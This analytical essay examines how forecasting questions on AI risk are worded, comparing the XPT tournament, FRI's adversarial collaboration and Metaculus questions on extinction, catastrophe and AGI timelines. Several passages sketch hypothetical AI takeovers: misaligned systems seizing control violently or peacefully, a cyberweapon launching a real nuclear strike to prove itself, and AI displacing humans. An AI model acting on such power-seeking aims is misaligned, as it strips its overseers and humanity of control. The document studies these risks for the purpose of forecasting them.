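A reader of Hadshar's post asked why a tournament with "existential risk" in its name had chosen extinction and catastrophe as its outcomes. Someone involved in the project, who had not been there when the organisers set the questions, guessed, plausibly, that these outcomes were easier to operationalize.

A forecast for existential risk needn't fall between the two forecasts the organisers had collected, although the reader expected it to. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require 800 million deaths, or any deaths, so a forecaster could consistently think it more likely than a catastrophe that kills that many people. The only firm limit is that an existential catastrophe caused by AI can't be less likely than extinction caused by AI, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe.

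Another commenter wanted tournaments to cover outcomes such as a dictatorship strengthened by AI and a permanent loss of control to autonomous systems. The commenter thought the date when humans lost control mattered more than the date of any later disaster, because people could do little to change what followed. Under the XPT's rules, if AI systems took irreversible control in 2090 and killed everyone in 2110, the correct answer to both questions for 2100 would be no.

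The low forecasts for deaths may not have captured everything the forecasters cared about. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded compared with other risks, which would explain the answers without any concern about outcomes other than deaths. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in their final answers.

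Disempowerment is harder to count than deaths, but a question writer can measure some versions of it, such as by counting the citizens whom AI systems prevent from voting. FRI later tried broader outcomes too. For example, it included an unrecoverable collapse as an outcome in the project behind *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

### What counts as AI causing the deaths

The organisers also had to define when AI counted as the cause. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) restates the XPT's rule for extinction, which required AI to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This covered events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the preceding year.

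The rule applies regardless of the AI system's objectives. If terrorists used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen that they could not have designed themselves, and released it within a year, AI would count as the cause. Carlsmith's fourth premise covers only power-seeking by misaligned systems, so the same attack would not count under it.

War raises a similar difficulty. One team worried that overconfident armed forces would build AI into their strategic planning without understanding it, which could lead to nuclear war. Another pointed out that AI far short of general intelligence could cause a disaster if people used it in already dangerous areas, such as work with nuclear materials or pathogens. In a third team's scenario, a cyberweapon passes a test by launching a simulated nuclear attack, then launches a real one to prove itself. That system is pursuing something its makers didn't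 intend, but it isn't obviously trying to gain or keep power. All three kinds of disaster could pass the "but for" test, but only the last is even close to Carlsmith's premise.

The next table applies the criteria to four imagined futures. It assumes that the cause rule was the same for both XPT questions and that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as premise 6 claims.

| What happens by the deadline | XPT catastrophe | XPT extinction | Carlsmith's premises 4 to 6 |
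|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI systems take permanent control and almost nobody dies | No | No | Yes |
| Terrorists use an obedient AI system to make a pathogen that kills 15% of humanity, and the world recovers | Yes | No | No |
| A faulty AI warning system starts a nuclear war that kills 30% of humanity, and the world recovers | Yes | No | No |
| Misaligned AI systems take control and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

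The XPT's extinction question has a narrower outcome than Carlsmith's argument but includes a broader range of causes. The narrower outcome should lower the forecasts, while the broader range of causes should raise them. Nobody asked participants how much of their probability came from misuse, war or misaligned systems, so the superforecasters' 0.38% could be higher or lower than the probability they would have given to Carlsmith's conclusion. His 2070 deadline makes the comparison even harder.

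The cause rule would also be difficult for a judge to apply. Suppose an AI system starts a nuclear war, and famine reduces the population to below 5,000 four years later. AI was involved within the year before "the event" if the event is the war, but its involvement may have ended three years too early if the event is the population falling below 5,000. The rule could also exclude a case in which an AI system designs a pathogen that somebody steals and releases several years later.

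The "but for" test requires the judge to estimate what would have happened without the AI system. Suppose two countries are already close to war and a false alarm from an AI system starts one. The judge has to decide how likely war would have been without the alarm. If the judge puts that chance at one in three, war would hardly have been "extremely unlikely", and the question would probably resolve no. By the second half of the century, AI systems may be part of every army, bank and power grid. Substantial involvement would then be easy to show in almost any disaster, and the verdict would depend mostly on the judge's guess about what would have happened without AI.

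### The same threshold with other forecasters

McCaslin and colleagues reused the XPT's extinction threshold in interviews with 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk. Thirteen of those experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, whereas the median among the XPT's AI experts was 3%. The interviewers found most of these people through recommendations from funders and their own contacts, so their answers shouldn't be read as the view of the field. The interviewees may also have interpreted the outcome more loosely than the XPT's forecasters did. The published interview guide recommends that interviewers have a precise definition ready in case people ask, but adds that interviewees can think of the outcome in a common-sense way.

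FRI also put the question on public forecasting sites. The user lbiii (2024) posted the Metaculus version, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. In October 2025, the forecast from 76 forecasters was 2%, about five times the XPT superforecasters' median and two-thirds of the experts', though the questions are meant to cover the same event. The Metaculus question opened 21 months after the XPT ended, and its forecasters chose to take part, so we can't tell from their answers which of the XPT's groups was closer to the truth.

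Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) already offered a way to reach a similar number by splitting the risk into a chain of conditional questions. Forecasters first estimate how likely it is that any catastrophe will reduce the human population by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. They then estimate how likely AI is to be the cause if that happens, and how likely an AI catastrophe is to reduce the population by 95% or more.

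| Link in the chain | Forecast | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe reduces the population by at least 10% (March 2024) | 36% | 36% |
| If so, an AI "failure-mode" is the cause (October 2025) | 27% | 9.7% |
| If so, the population falls by at least 95% (March 2025) | 45% | 4.4% |

These forecasts were made on different dates by different groups, with 433 forecasters on the second link and 241 on the third. Forecasters were extremely divided on the third link, and the range shown with the 45% ran from 13% to 86%. Replacing the 45% with the ends of that range would give a final product of 1.3% or 8.4%.

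When Hadshar compiled the XPT results, the chain gave 3.99% for an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people and 1.9% for one that killed more than 95%. Both products have since more than doubled. The increase must have come from the first two links, because the older figures imply about 48% for the third, slightly more than the 45% that Metaculus forecasters gave later.

Splitting the question up also shows where Metaculus and the XPT's superforecasters disagree. The superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe of any kind killing more than 10% of people by 2100, a quarter of the Metaculus figure. Their 2.13% for AI is 24% of that total, close to the 27% on Metaculus. So the two groups roughly agree on AI's share of the risk but disagree about the total risk.

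The final link stops well short of extinction. If 95% of people died, about 400 million would remain, 80,000 times the XPT's threshold. Another Metaculus question asks whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, and 44 forecasters put the probability at 22%. Multiplying the chain by this lowers the product to about 1%, half the 2% that forecasters gave when asked directly. But the 22% covers collapses from any cause, including pandemics, whose survivors could start rebuilding. It may be too low for an AI takeover, because survivors might still have to contend with the AI systems.

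On a natural reading, "failure-mode" excludes deaths caused by a terrorist whose AI system works as intended, whereas the XPT's "but for" test would include them. The chain and the 5,000-person question therefore differ in cause as well as in the number of deaths.

### A trillion dollars beside 800 million deaths

A table in Hadshar's post compares the XPT medians with earlier forecasts of AI risk. In the row for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humans, the first comparison is Carlsmith's figure of about 14% by 2070, which, according to a footnote, is his probability that the first four premises are all true. But the fourth premise requires only high-impact power-seeking, such as causing $1 trillion of damage, and can be true even if nobody dies.

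Premise 4's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is far lower than the XPT's threshold of 10% of humanity dying. Covid-19 cost the United States alone many times a trillion dollars, by the estimate Carlsmith cites, but killed far less than 10% of humanity. AI systems that crippled banks and power grids could satisfy premise 4 many times over while killing hundreds of millions fewer people than the XPT's definition of catastrophe requires. Carlsmith's report gives no probability for 10% of people dying, so none of its estimates belong in that row.

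Carlsmith's number in the row is more than six times that of the XPT's superforecasters, but the two numbers are for different events. When Good Judgment asked a different group of superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises, the product of their medians for the first four was 10.4%, not far below his 13.5%, so there is little sign of a sixfold disagreement about the event he described.

The extinction row has similar problems. It compares the XPT's figures with seven others, but only one, Sandberg and Bostrom's 5%, is an estimate of human extinction itself. The Metaculus figure allows for 400 million survivors. The other five, including Carlsmith's 5% and Toby Ord's 10%, are for existential catastrophe or a drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hadshar warns that other forecasts may use different definitions and dates, gives the wording in footnotes, and notes that Ord's definition is broader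 than the XPT's.

Hadshar nevertheless concludes that Ord and the XPT's superforecasters agree that the risk from AI is roughly ten times the risk from nuclear weapons. But in her own table, Ord gives AI 10% and nuclear war 0.1%, a ratio of 100 to 1, while the superforecasters' extinction figures for 2100 give about 5 to 1. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, because Ord's outcome includes futures in which people survive under the permanent control of AI systems, and nuclear weapons have no obvious equivalent. Ord may also consider AI more dangerous than the superforecasters do. A table that mixes existential catastrophe with extinction can't separate these explanations.

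## Negotiating one definition between sceptical and concerned forecasters

The XPT's count of deaths left out futures in which people survive but lose control. For its next project on AI risk, in April and May 2023, FRI wanted to ask about an outcome closer to "existential catastrophe". Before choosing the wording, it consulted people who took the risk seriously.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, practise stating each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. FRI recruited two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, whom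 FRI expected to put the probability of a catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved these researchers.

Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the two sides never properly engaged with each other, so FRI asked for much more work this time. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had extra reading and could question AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. Participants also proposed cruxes that would resolve by 2030. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately.

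The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the sceptics because they were sceptical, which limits what we can conclude from their forecasts. In the comments on FRI's summary, one participant objected that failing to persuade such a group is very different from failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters. One of the two sceptical domain experts replied that the result was still informative, because long debate could have exposed holes in the sceptics' thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. The selection matters less for comparing definitions. The same 22 people answered several differently worded questions, so we can learn something about the wording from how their answers changed, even though FRI's selection partly determined the size of the original gap.

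### A collapse that lasts a million years

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Either of two outcomes would count:

1. Humanity goes extinct.
2. Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse". This means that world GDP stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the human population stays below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

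This definition and the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors each cover some outcomes that the other excludes. If the population fell to 4,000 and recovered over the next few centuries, the XPT's extinction question would resolve yes and this one would resolve no. If half a million people lived on for a million years without ever growing in number, this question would resolve yes and the XPT's would resolve no.

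A judge could settle most "no" answers at the start of 2100. If the world then had more than a million people and an economy above $1 trillion, no qualifying collapse could have begun. A "yes" would be much harder to settle, because extinction would leave nobody to record it, and survivors of a collapse would have to wait until about the year 1,002,100 to be sure, since a recovery before then would change the answer to "no".

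The question therefore passes most of the clairvoyance test, but no one could judge it in practice. A number of years is clearer than the word "permanent" in Carlsmith's fifth premise, but anyone judging a collapse in 2100 would still have to predict whether humanity would ever recover.

Under FRI's definition, AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a pre-selected panel believed the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI technology after 2022. The panel would consist of people who worked for Open Philanthropy at the time of the project, half of them specialists in global health and half in reducing long-run risks to humanity. Even a panel member who was 25 in 2023 would be 102 in 2100, so in practice forecasters had to imagine what the panel would have thought.

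The cause rule is also broad, since it includes misuse and war and drops the XPT's requirement that AI be involved within the preceding year. One sceptic, to whom FRI gave the alias Blake, applied the same wording to a question about mass deaths and expected AI to be so widespread that almost any disaster short of an asteroid strike would involve it.

FRI also had to define a human. Anyone descended from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births would qualify, as would anyone who could have children with them. So would anyone whom at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would place in the genus *Homo*. If all humans chose to become digital entities, that would not count as a catastrophe, even though no biological humans would remain. This exception applies only if the change was voluntary, and researchers at Open Philanthropy would have to decide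 unclear cases.

Even with all this detail, one sceptic changed their forecast twice, partly because they had reread the definition. At first they had paid too much attention to the million years. They raised their forecast after realising that a collapse this century would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220, and because they had learned more about the risks that developers of the technology saw. Later they lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion would be more than 99% smaller than today's and would probably mean that at least 85% of people had died. They also lowered it because a military AI race now seemed less dangerous to them.

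### What FRI left out of Ord's definition

FRI had started from a definition closer to Toby Ord's, in which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord's definition covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that it can't escape.

Josh Rosenberg of FRI later explained why it had dropped dystopia and the destruction of potential from the definition. After several interviews with experts and further discussion, FRI still had no satisfactory resolution criteria for a dystopia, and it had even more trouble with the destruction of potential. Its concerned advisers agreed to drop both because they thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

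The main obstacle was probably finding something to measure rather than the length of time, since FRI was willing to write a million years into the definition of collapse. A collapse can be measured with GDP and population statistics, but no statistical office publishes a figure for humanity's remaining potential. To estimate it, a judge would need a view on which futures are possible and how good they would be. Carlsmith had met the same difficulty in his footnote on the value of the future.

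### The forecasts after two months

The table gives each group's forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, under the agreed definition.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, with the ratio between them falling from 250 to 167. The most worried sceptic's final forecast was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they became more worried.

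Little of the change in forecasts came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. A fourth had revised an estimate of how often humans had driven related species extinct, and a fifth gave no reason.

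The remaining participant had started with the highest forecast in the project, 65%, and ended at 55%. This participant had come to put more weight on futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out, and tentatively gave them 10%. The drop in the forecast may therefore come mostly or entirely from moving probability from an outcome that FRI counted to one that it didn't, rather than from greater confidence in human control.

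One of the sceptics treated the wording as less important. This person had also answered Carlsmith's series of questions, and their final probability there was about a hundredth of their forecast in FRI's project. They thought the two sets of questions had the same intent despite the different phrasing, and lowered their FRI forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%. But the difference needn't have been a mistake, because Carlsmith's argument has an earlier deadline and covers only misaligned power-seeking, although it also includes takeovers that leave people alive.

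### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought such takeovers were the main problem with FRI's definition. He estimated it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. By his estimate, someone who gave such catastrophes a 40% chance would have to report about 10% to FRI.

Greenblatt expected AI systems that took control to produce enormous economic growth, and expected whoever was in power to keep at least some humans alive. In one of his examples, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, perhaps a billionth. They might leave this share out of slight kindness or as part of some trade. If the economy is large enough, even that share could support a huge human population. In this scenario, GDP never falls below $1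 trillion and the population never falls below 1 million, so the question resolves no.

He also described takeovers with no mass killing. AI systems might gain control of an AI company, partner with a powerful country, effectively take over that country and quickly gain more power. At first, killing people would offend their human allies, and once they no longer needed allies, they would have no reason to kill anyone. Alternatively, AI systems might obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. Greenblatt accepted that people could disagree about how bad these futures would be, since everyone now alive might live comfortably. He still counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would have lost most of its long-run potential.

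In another of his cases, AI systems kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of them, and later restore a human population. This scenario doesn't meet FRI's criteria because the collapse isn't permanent. He also thought that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without taking over, for example by helping to make a totalitarian government permanent. He thought this probably wouldn't meet the criteria either.

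A loophole in the GDP clause could make some of these cases count after all. When FRI asked the same participants about economic growth, its rules excluded production by AI that humans don't control. The published criteria for existential catastrophe contain no such rule. If a judge applied it anyway, a takeover that left humans controlling less than $1 trillion of output a year could count as an unrecoverable collapse, even while the AI systems' economy was booming. Greenblatt's first example could therefore resolve either way, depending on whether the judge included the AI systems' production in world GDP.

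Several concerned participants expected a takeover to be deadly. One, with the alias Xander, saw no reason why a superintelligent system should leave Earth's resources to humans when it needed those resources most and could easily kill over 90% of people. Another, Riley, argued that systems misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would probably not care about the rest. If they are right, FRI's definition would cover most takeovers, because few would leave many survivors.

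A low forecast on FRI's question doesn't show that a forecaster expects humans to stay in charge. Flint, one of the sceptics, asked why an AI system should want to kill everyone when it could subjugate people or cooperate with them on unequal terms. Blake said an AI system could use humanity without having to defeat it. Another sceptic said of vastly superintelligent AI that "of course it will take power", but expected it to have learned values favourable to humans from its training.

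### Rosenberg's reply

Rosenberg answered that FRI had checked whether the gap depended on its definition of existential catastrophe. It had also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics considered this outcome about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, but the two groups were still far apart. Rosenberg added that, based on a small amount of data, switching to this outcome had made little difference to which cruxes looked most useful.

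The check shows that the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive on remote islands. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe is 63% of its median for mass death, while the sceptics' is 12%, which suggests that the sceptics thought humanity would usually recover. In interviews and written rationales, some of them described a major collapse after which people rebuilt and either controlled AI or stopped developing it.

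However, a question about mass death can't test most of Greenblatt's objection. It would count a very violent takeover that left survivors, but not one in which AI systems bought or negotiated their way to power. Greenblatt conceded that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him, presumably because its forecast for mass death was so high. But a high forecast for deadly takeovers doesn't rule out a high forecast for peaceful ones.

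### Broader harms and longer horizons

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also ran a survey on a wider range of outcomes. Six of them made up a cluster of bad futures:

- humans use AI to cause extinction
- AI causes extinction intentionally
- AI causes extinction unintentionally
- AI, or people using it, reduces the population to less than half its 2023 level
- people use AI to cause great harm, and typical human well-being falls below 4 out of 10
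- AI itself lowers well-being below 4 out of 10, through misalignment, accidents or side effects

FRI measured well-being by the average score that people in the median country give their own lives in the World Happiness Report. For 2020 to 2022, that country was Bolivia, with a score of 5.7. None of the last three outcomes has to be permanent.

The concerned group's median implied a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes within a thousand years, and the sceptics' implied 30%. FRI presented this as evidence that the groups disagree less about AI's long-run effects than about existential catastrophe by 2100. But the comparison changes both the outcome and the deadline. The survey also included a version of the cluster with a 2100 deadline, so we can partly separate the two changes.

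| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| At least one of the cluster by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| At least one of the cluster within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Broadening the outcome accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, but it widens the gap in percentage points from about 20 to 27. Only the longer horizon narrows that gap. The concerned group gave the cluster a 3% chance between 2100 and 2200 and 1% between 2200 and 3023, whereas the sceptics gave it 12% and 20%. FRI didn't ask for the probability of an existential catastrophe, under its own definition, within a thousand years, so we can't tell what effect the longer horizon would have had on its own.

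The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%. The 30% figure is 100% minus the sceptics' median of 70% for none of the outcomes happening. Medians don't have to add up to 100%, so neither total is wrong, but the gap between the two groups' thousand-year forecasts could be 10 points or almost nothing, depending on the method.

The groups were also worried about different things. Before 2100, the sceptics' medians for the two low-well-being outcomes were 4% and 2.5%, together 86% of the total for all six outcomes. Their three extinction medians add up to about 0.06%. The concerned group's six medians add up to 23.5 percentage points, of which extinction accounts for 15.5 and low well-being for 3. That total is well below the 35% the group gave for the whole cluster, so these shares are rough. Still, the sceptics' 7.6% and the concerned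 group's 35% are mostly forecasts of different futures. FRI asked about later periods only for the cluster as a whole, so the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years can't be broken down by outcome, but it may also mostly reflect low well-being.

Broadening the outcome in this way still doesn't capture a loss of control. The survey had a separate outcome for futures in which people widely use powerful AI, the population stays above half its 2023 level and typical well-being is above 8 out of 10. A world permanently ruled by AI systems would fall under this outcome if they kept people happy. The concerned group gave the outcome a 38% probability and the sceptics gave it 13.5%, but neither figure shows how much of that probability came from worlds in which humans were still in charge.

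### When AI displaces humans

In its one question about power, FRI asked participants for the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The balance of power between AI and humans would also have to be at least as lopsided as the one between humans and other species in 2023.

The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 in the sceptical group. Three sceptics answered "Never", which FRI took to mean that they thought the event had a less than 50% chance of ever happening.

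The sceptics gave a late date even though they expected AI to become highly intelligent. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, compared with the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and physical skills to develop more slowly than mental ones. They also gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist without being in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some thought humans and AI might gradually merge, which would make it unclear whether AI had displaced humans.

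Rosenberg said that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had added the question because some participants and early readers wanted to discuss "AI takeover", which they feared more than mass death. The published question lists contain no other question on takeover. He called this one highly imperfect because a future in which people freely chose to rely on AI advisers would also count as takeover. Some participants said they didn't necessarily see displacement as bad, and FRI acknowledged that its definition of takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The question also makes each forecaster the judge of their own answer, and none of the sceptics will be alive in 2450 to say whether they agree.

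Even so, the concerned group's answers suggest how much the main definition may leave out. Someone who held both of the group's median views would think AI at least 50% likely to displace humans by 2045, but only 20% likely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They would therefore see at least a 30% chance of a future in which AI becomes the dominant power and FRI's question still resolves no. Such futures include good outcomes as well as the takeovers Greenblatt had in mind, and nobody asked participants how likely they thought each kind was.

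To separate them, Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. Rosenberg thought this was a helpful direction for future questions. But well-behaved systems with enough power would also meet that condition, so Greenblatt added a second one, that either nobody intended the systems to take over from humans, or the people who did would later think it much better to have kept control or appointed better-aligned systems. He regretted that the wording had to be so complex. A judge would have to establish what the AI systems were capable of, what their makers had intended and whether those people would regret it, possibly in a world where the AI systems controlled the evidence.

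## Defining the AI whose arrival is forecast

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend partly on when systems capable of causing one will exist. The XPT's organisers described such systems in four ways, two in the tournament and two in a survey afterwards. Hadshar reports the answers, and the table gives the superforecasters' medians. The last column restates them as forecasts for 2070, as far as possible.

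| What has to happen | Superforecasters' median | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests ("advanced AI") | 2060 | Over 50% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | About 42% |
| AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 13% |
| World GDP rises more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.75% by 2070 | 3.75% |

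The 42% figure depends on assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2100. It is close to the 40% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave for AGI by 2070.

To count as advanced AI, a single publicly known system would have to "reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test". In a Turing test, judges converse with a program and a person and try to tell which is which, and in an adversarial one they do their best to expose the program. The system would also need "high competency" at answering questions in many fields and at solving interview-level programming problems, and would have to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. These criteria all measure performance under test conditions, so a system could meet them without anyone using it for work.

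The question about Bostrom, the philosopher known for his book *Superintelligence*, has an observable outcome, but it lets him decide what counts as AGI, so forecasters had to predict his standards as well as the technology. The longest version runs to 2100, when Bostrom would turn 127, so it needs someone to stand in for him. The superforecasters' forecast of 74.8% suggests they weren't thinking about his lifespan. The Forecasting Research Institute will next check this question in 2030.

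The survey defined AGI as "any scenario in which cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". Full substitution would include the work of plumbers and nurses, so it would require capable robots as well as good software. But the definition also counts AI that brings about "a comparably profound transformation", economic or otherwise, and a judge would have to decide which transformations were comparable.

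The GDP question measures a possible consequence of AI, but it doesn't require AI to be the cause. It compares each year with the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump wouldn't count. An economy growing by 15% a year doubles in about five years. AI could replace most workers without causing growth that fast, perhaps because power stations and factories take time to build.

### How much of the gap is due to the definitions

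A forecaster could believe all four medians without contradiction, expecting AI to pass the tests long before it replaces workers or speeds up growth. But the answers came from different exercises. FRI ran the survey from November 2022 to February 2023, without rewards for accuracy or discussion between forecasters. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was running. The survey medians come from 78 superforecasters, but only about 30 answered the tournament's questions on Bostrom and advanced AI.

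This seems to have made little difference for superforecasters. Nearly all who answered the Bostrom question also completed the survey, and leaving out the others moves the median for 2050 only from 20.5% to 21%. FRI also asked in both exercises whether GDP would rise by more than 15% by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey.

The domain experts' answers were much less stable. On the same GDP question, the median was 25% among the five in the tournament and 5% among the 23 in the survey. Their 46% for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 also comes from only five people, so it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

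The survey also shows what a label can do. It asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the 15% rise in GDP, and separately for the probability of the same rise by 2100, without the label. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high. In fact it was lower in every group:

| | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same rise in GDP by 2100 |
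|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts | 15% | 5% |

Both questions had the same number of respondents in each group. If they were the same people, at least some of them contradicted themselves, because the medians couldn't otherwise be in this order. They probably responded to the name "transformative AI" more than to its definition.

Hadshar gives another estimate, based on a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when someone could afford enough computing power to train software with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. With the superforecasters' hardware and spending forecasts as inputs, it gives about 35% by 2070, compared with their own 3.75% for transformative AI. Being able to afford the computing power is a weaker condition than having the system or seeing the growth it would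 cause. The model also uses Cotra's estimate of how much computing power is needed, which the superforecasters may not have accepted.

Some differences between groups of forecasters are too large for the definitions to explain. The XPT's definition of advanced AI shares three tests with a Metaculus question, but the Metaculus question replaces the XPT's Atari game with a test in which a robot must build a model car. The Metaculus test is probably harder, yet Metaculus's median in October 2022 was 2040, twenty years earlier than the XPT superforecasters' median. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gave a 31% chance that AGI would exist by 2030. Their definition required a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% with access to experts. The XPT's superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2035.

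At least some of these superforecasters knew that others expected AGI sooner. One team noted in its summary that Metaculus's date for AGI had moved 15 years closer in recent months, to 2042. It also described a split between members who extrapolated from the latest models and members who remembered 75 years of overoptimistic predictions. Events since then have favoured extrapolation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. This finding makes the XPT's late dates less credible, particularly for tests of capability. It is weaker evidence about GDP, which depends on much more than what AI can do.

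### Extinction forecasts that assume AGI

The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, first without any condition and then assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 0.225% and 1%, and the experts' were 2% and 6%.

We can use the 13% for AGI by 2070 to split the superforecasters' risk in two. If r is the risk in futures without AGI by then:

13% × 1% + 87% × r = 0.225%

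The first term is 0.13%, so futures with AGI by 2070 account for more than half of the total risk, although the superforecasters thought them unlikely. The remaining 0.095%, which implies an r of about 0.11%, comes from futures in which AGI arrives between 2071 and 2100 or in which less capable AI causes extinction.

The experts' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 25%, and the median among domain experts was 20%. Multiplying these figures by the experts' 6% estimate gives 1.2% to 1.5%, which is most of their 2% estimate.

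The two groups' disagreement about extinction came more from how dangerous they thought AGI would be than from whether they expected it by 2070. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' probability of AGI but kept their own estimates of the danger, their total extinction risk would have risen only to about 0.3%. If they had kept their 13% probability of AGI but accepted the experts' 6% risk of extinction given AGI, it would have risen to about 0.9%. Even if they had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would have been 1%, half the experts' overall figure.

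The 1% risk applies only under the survey's demanding definition of AGI. If AGI were instead defined by Bostrom's verdict, it would have about a 42% chance of arriving by 2070. A 1% risk in those futures would contribute 0.42% to the total risk, nearly twice the superforecasters' total of 0.225%. To keep their total unchanged, the risk given this kind of AGI could be no higher than about 0.54%. Multiplying the survey's 1% by someone else's probability of AGI may therefore produce an estimate that nobody holds.

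These figures are medians, so all of this is only indicative. The survey also defined extinction less precisely than the tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The survey's overall figure differs from that by 0.155 percentage points, which is more than the whole contribution from futures with AGI.

In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The match with the superforecasters' 1% is probably a coincidence, since the Metaculus question allows five years for extinction, while the survey allowed at least thirty.

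### Metaculus's two questions on AGI

Metaculus has had two questions on the arrival of AGI open since 2020. A user called Anthony wrote the older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which used to have the more ambitious title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus opened the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), seven months later.

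Both questions ask for the date when a single system can do four things. The table is based on the older question's earlier text, a copy of the harder question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and the comparison of AGI forecasts in Alvin Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* (2025).

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
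| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | An average of 90% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects |
| Maths or coding | 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on the APPS programming problems, with one attempt at each |
| Learning or manual skill | Exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
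| Who can already do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

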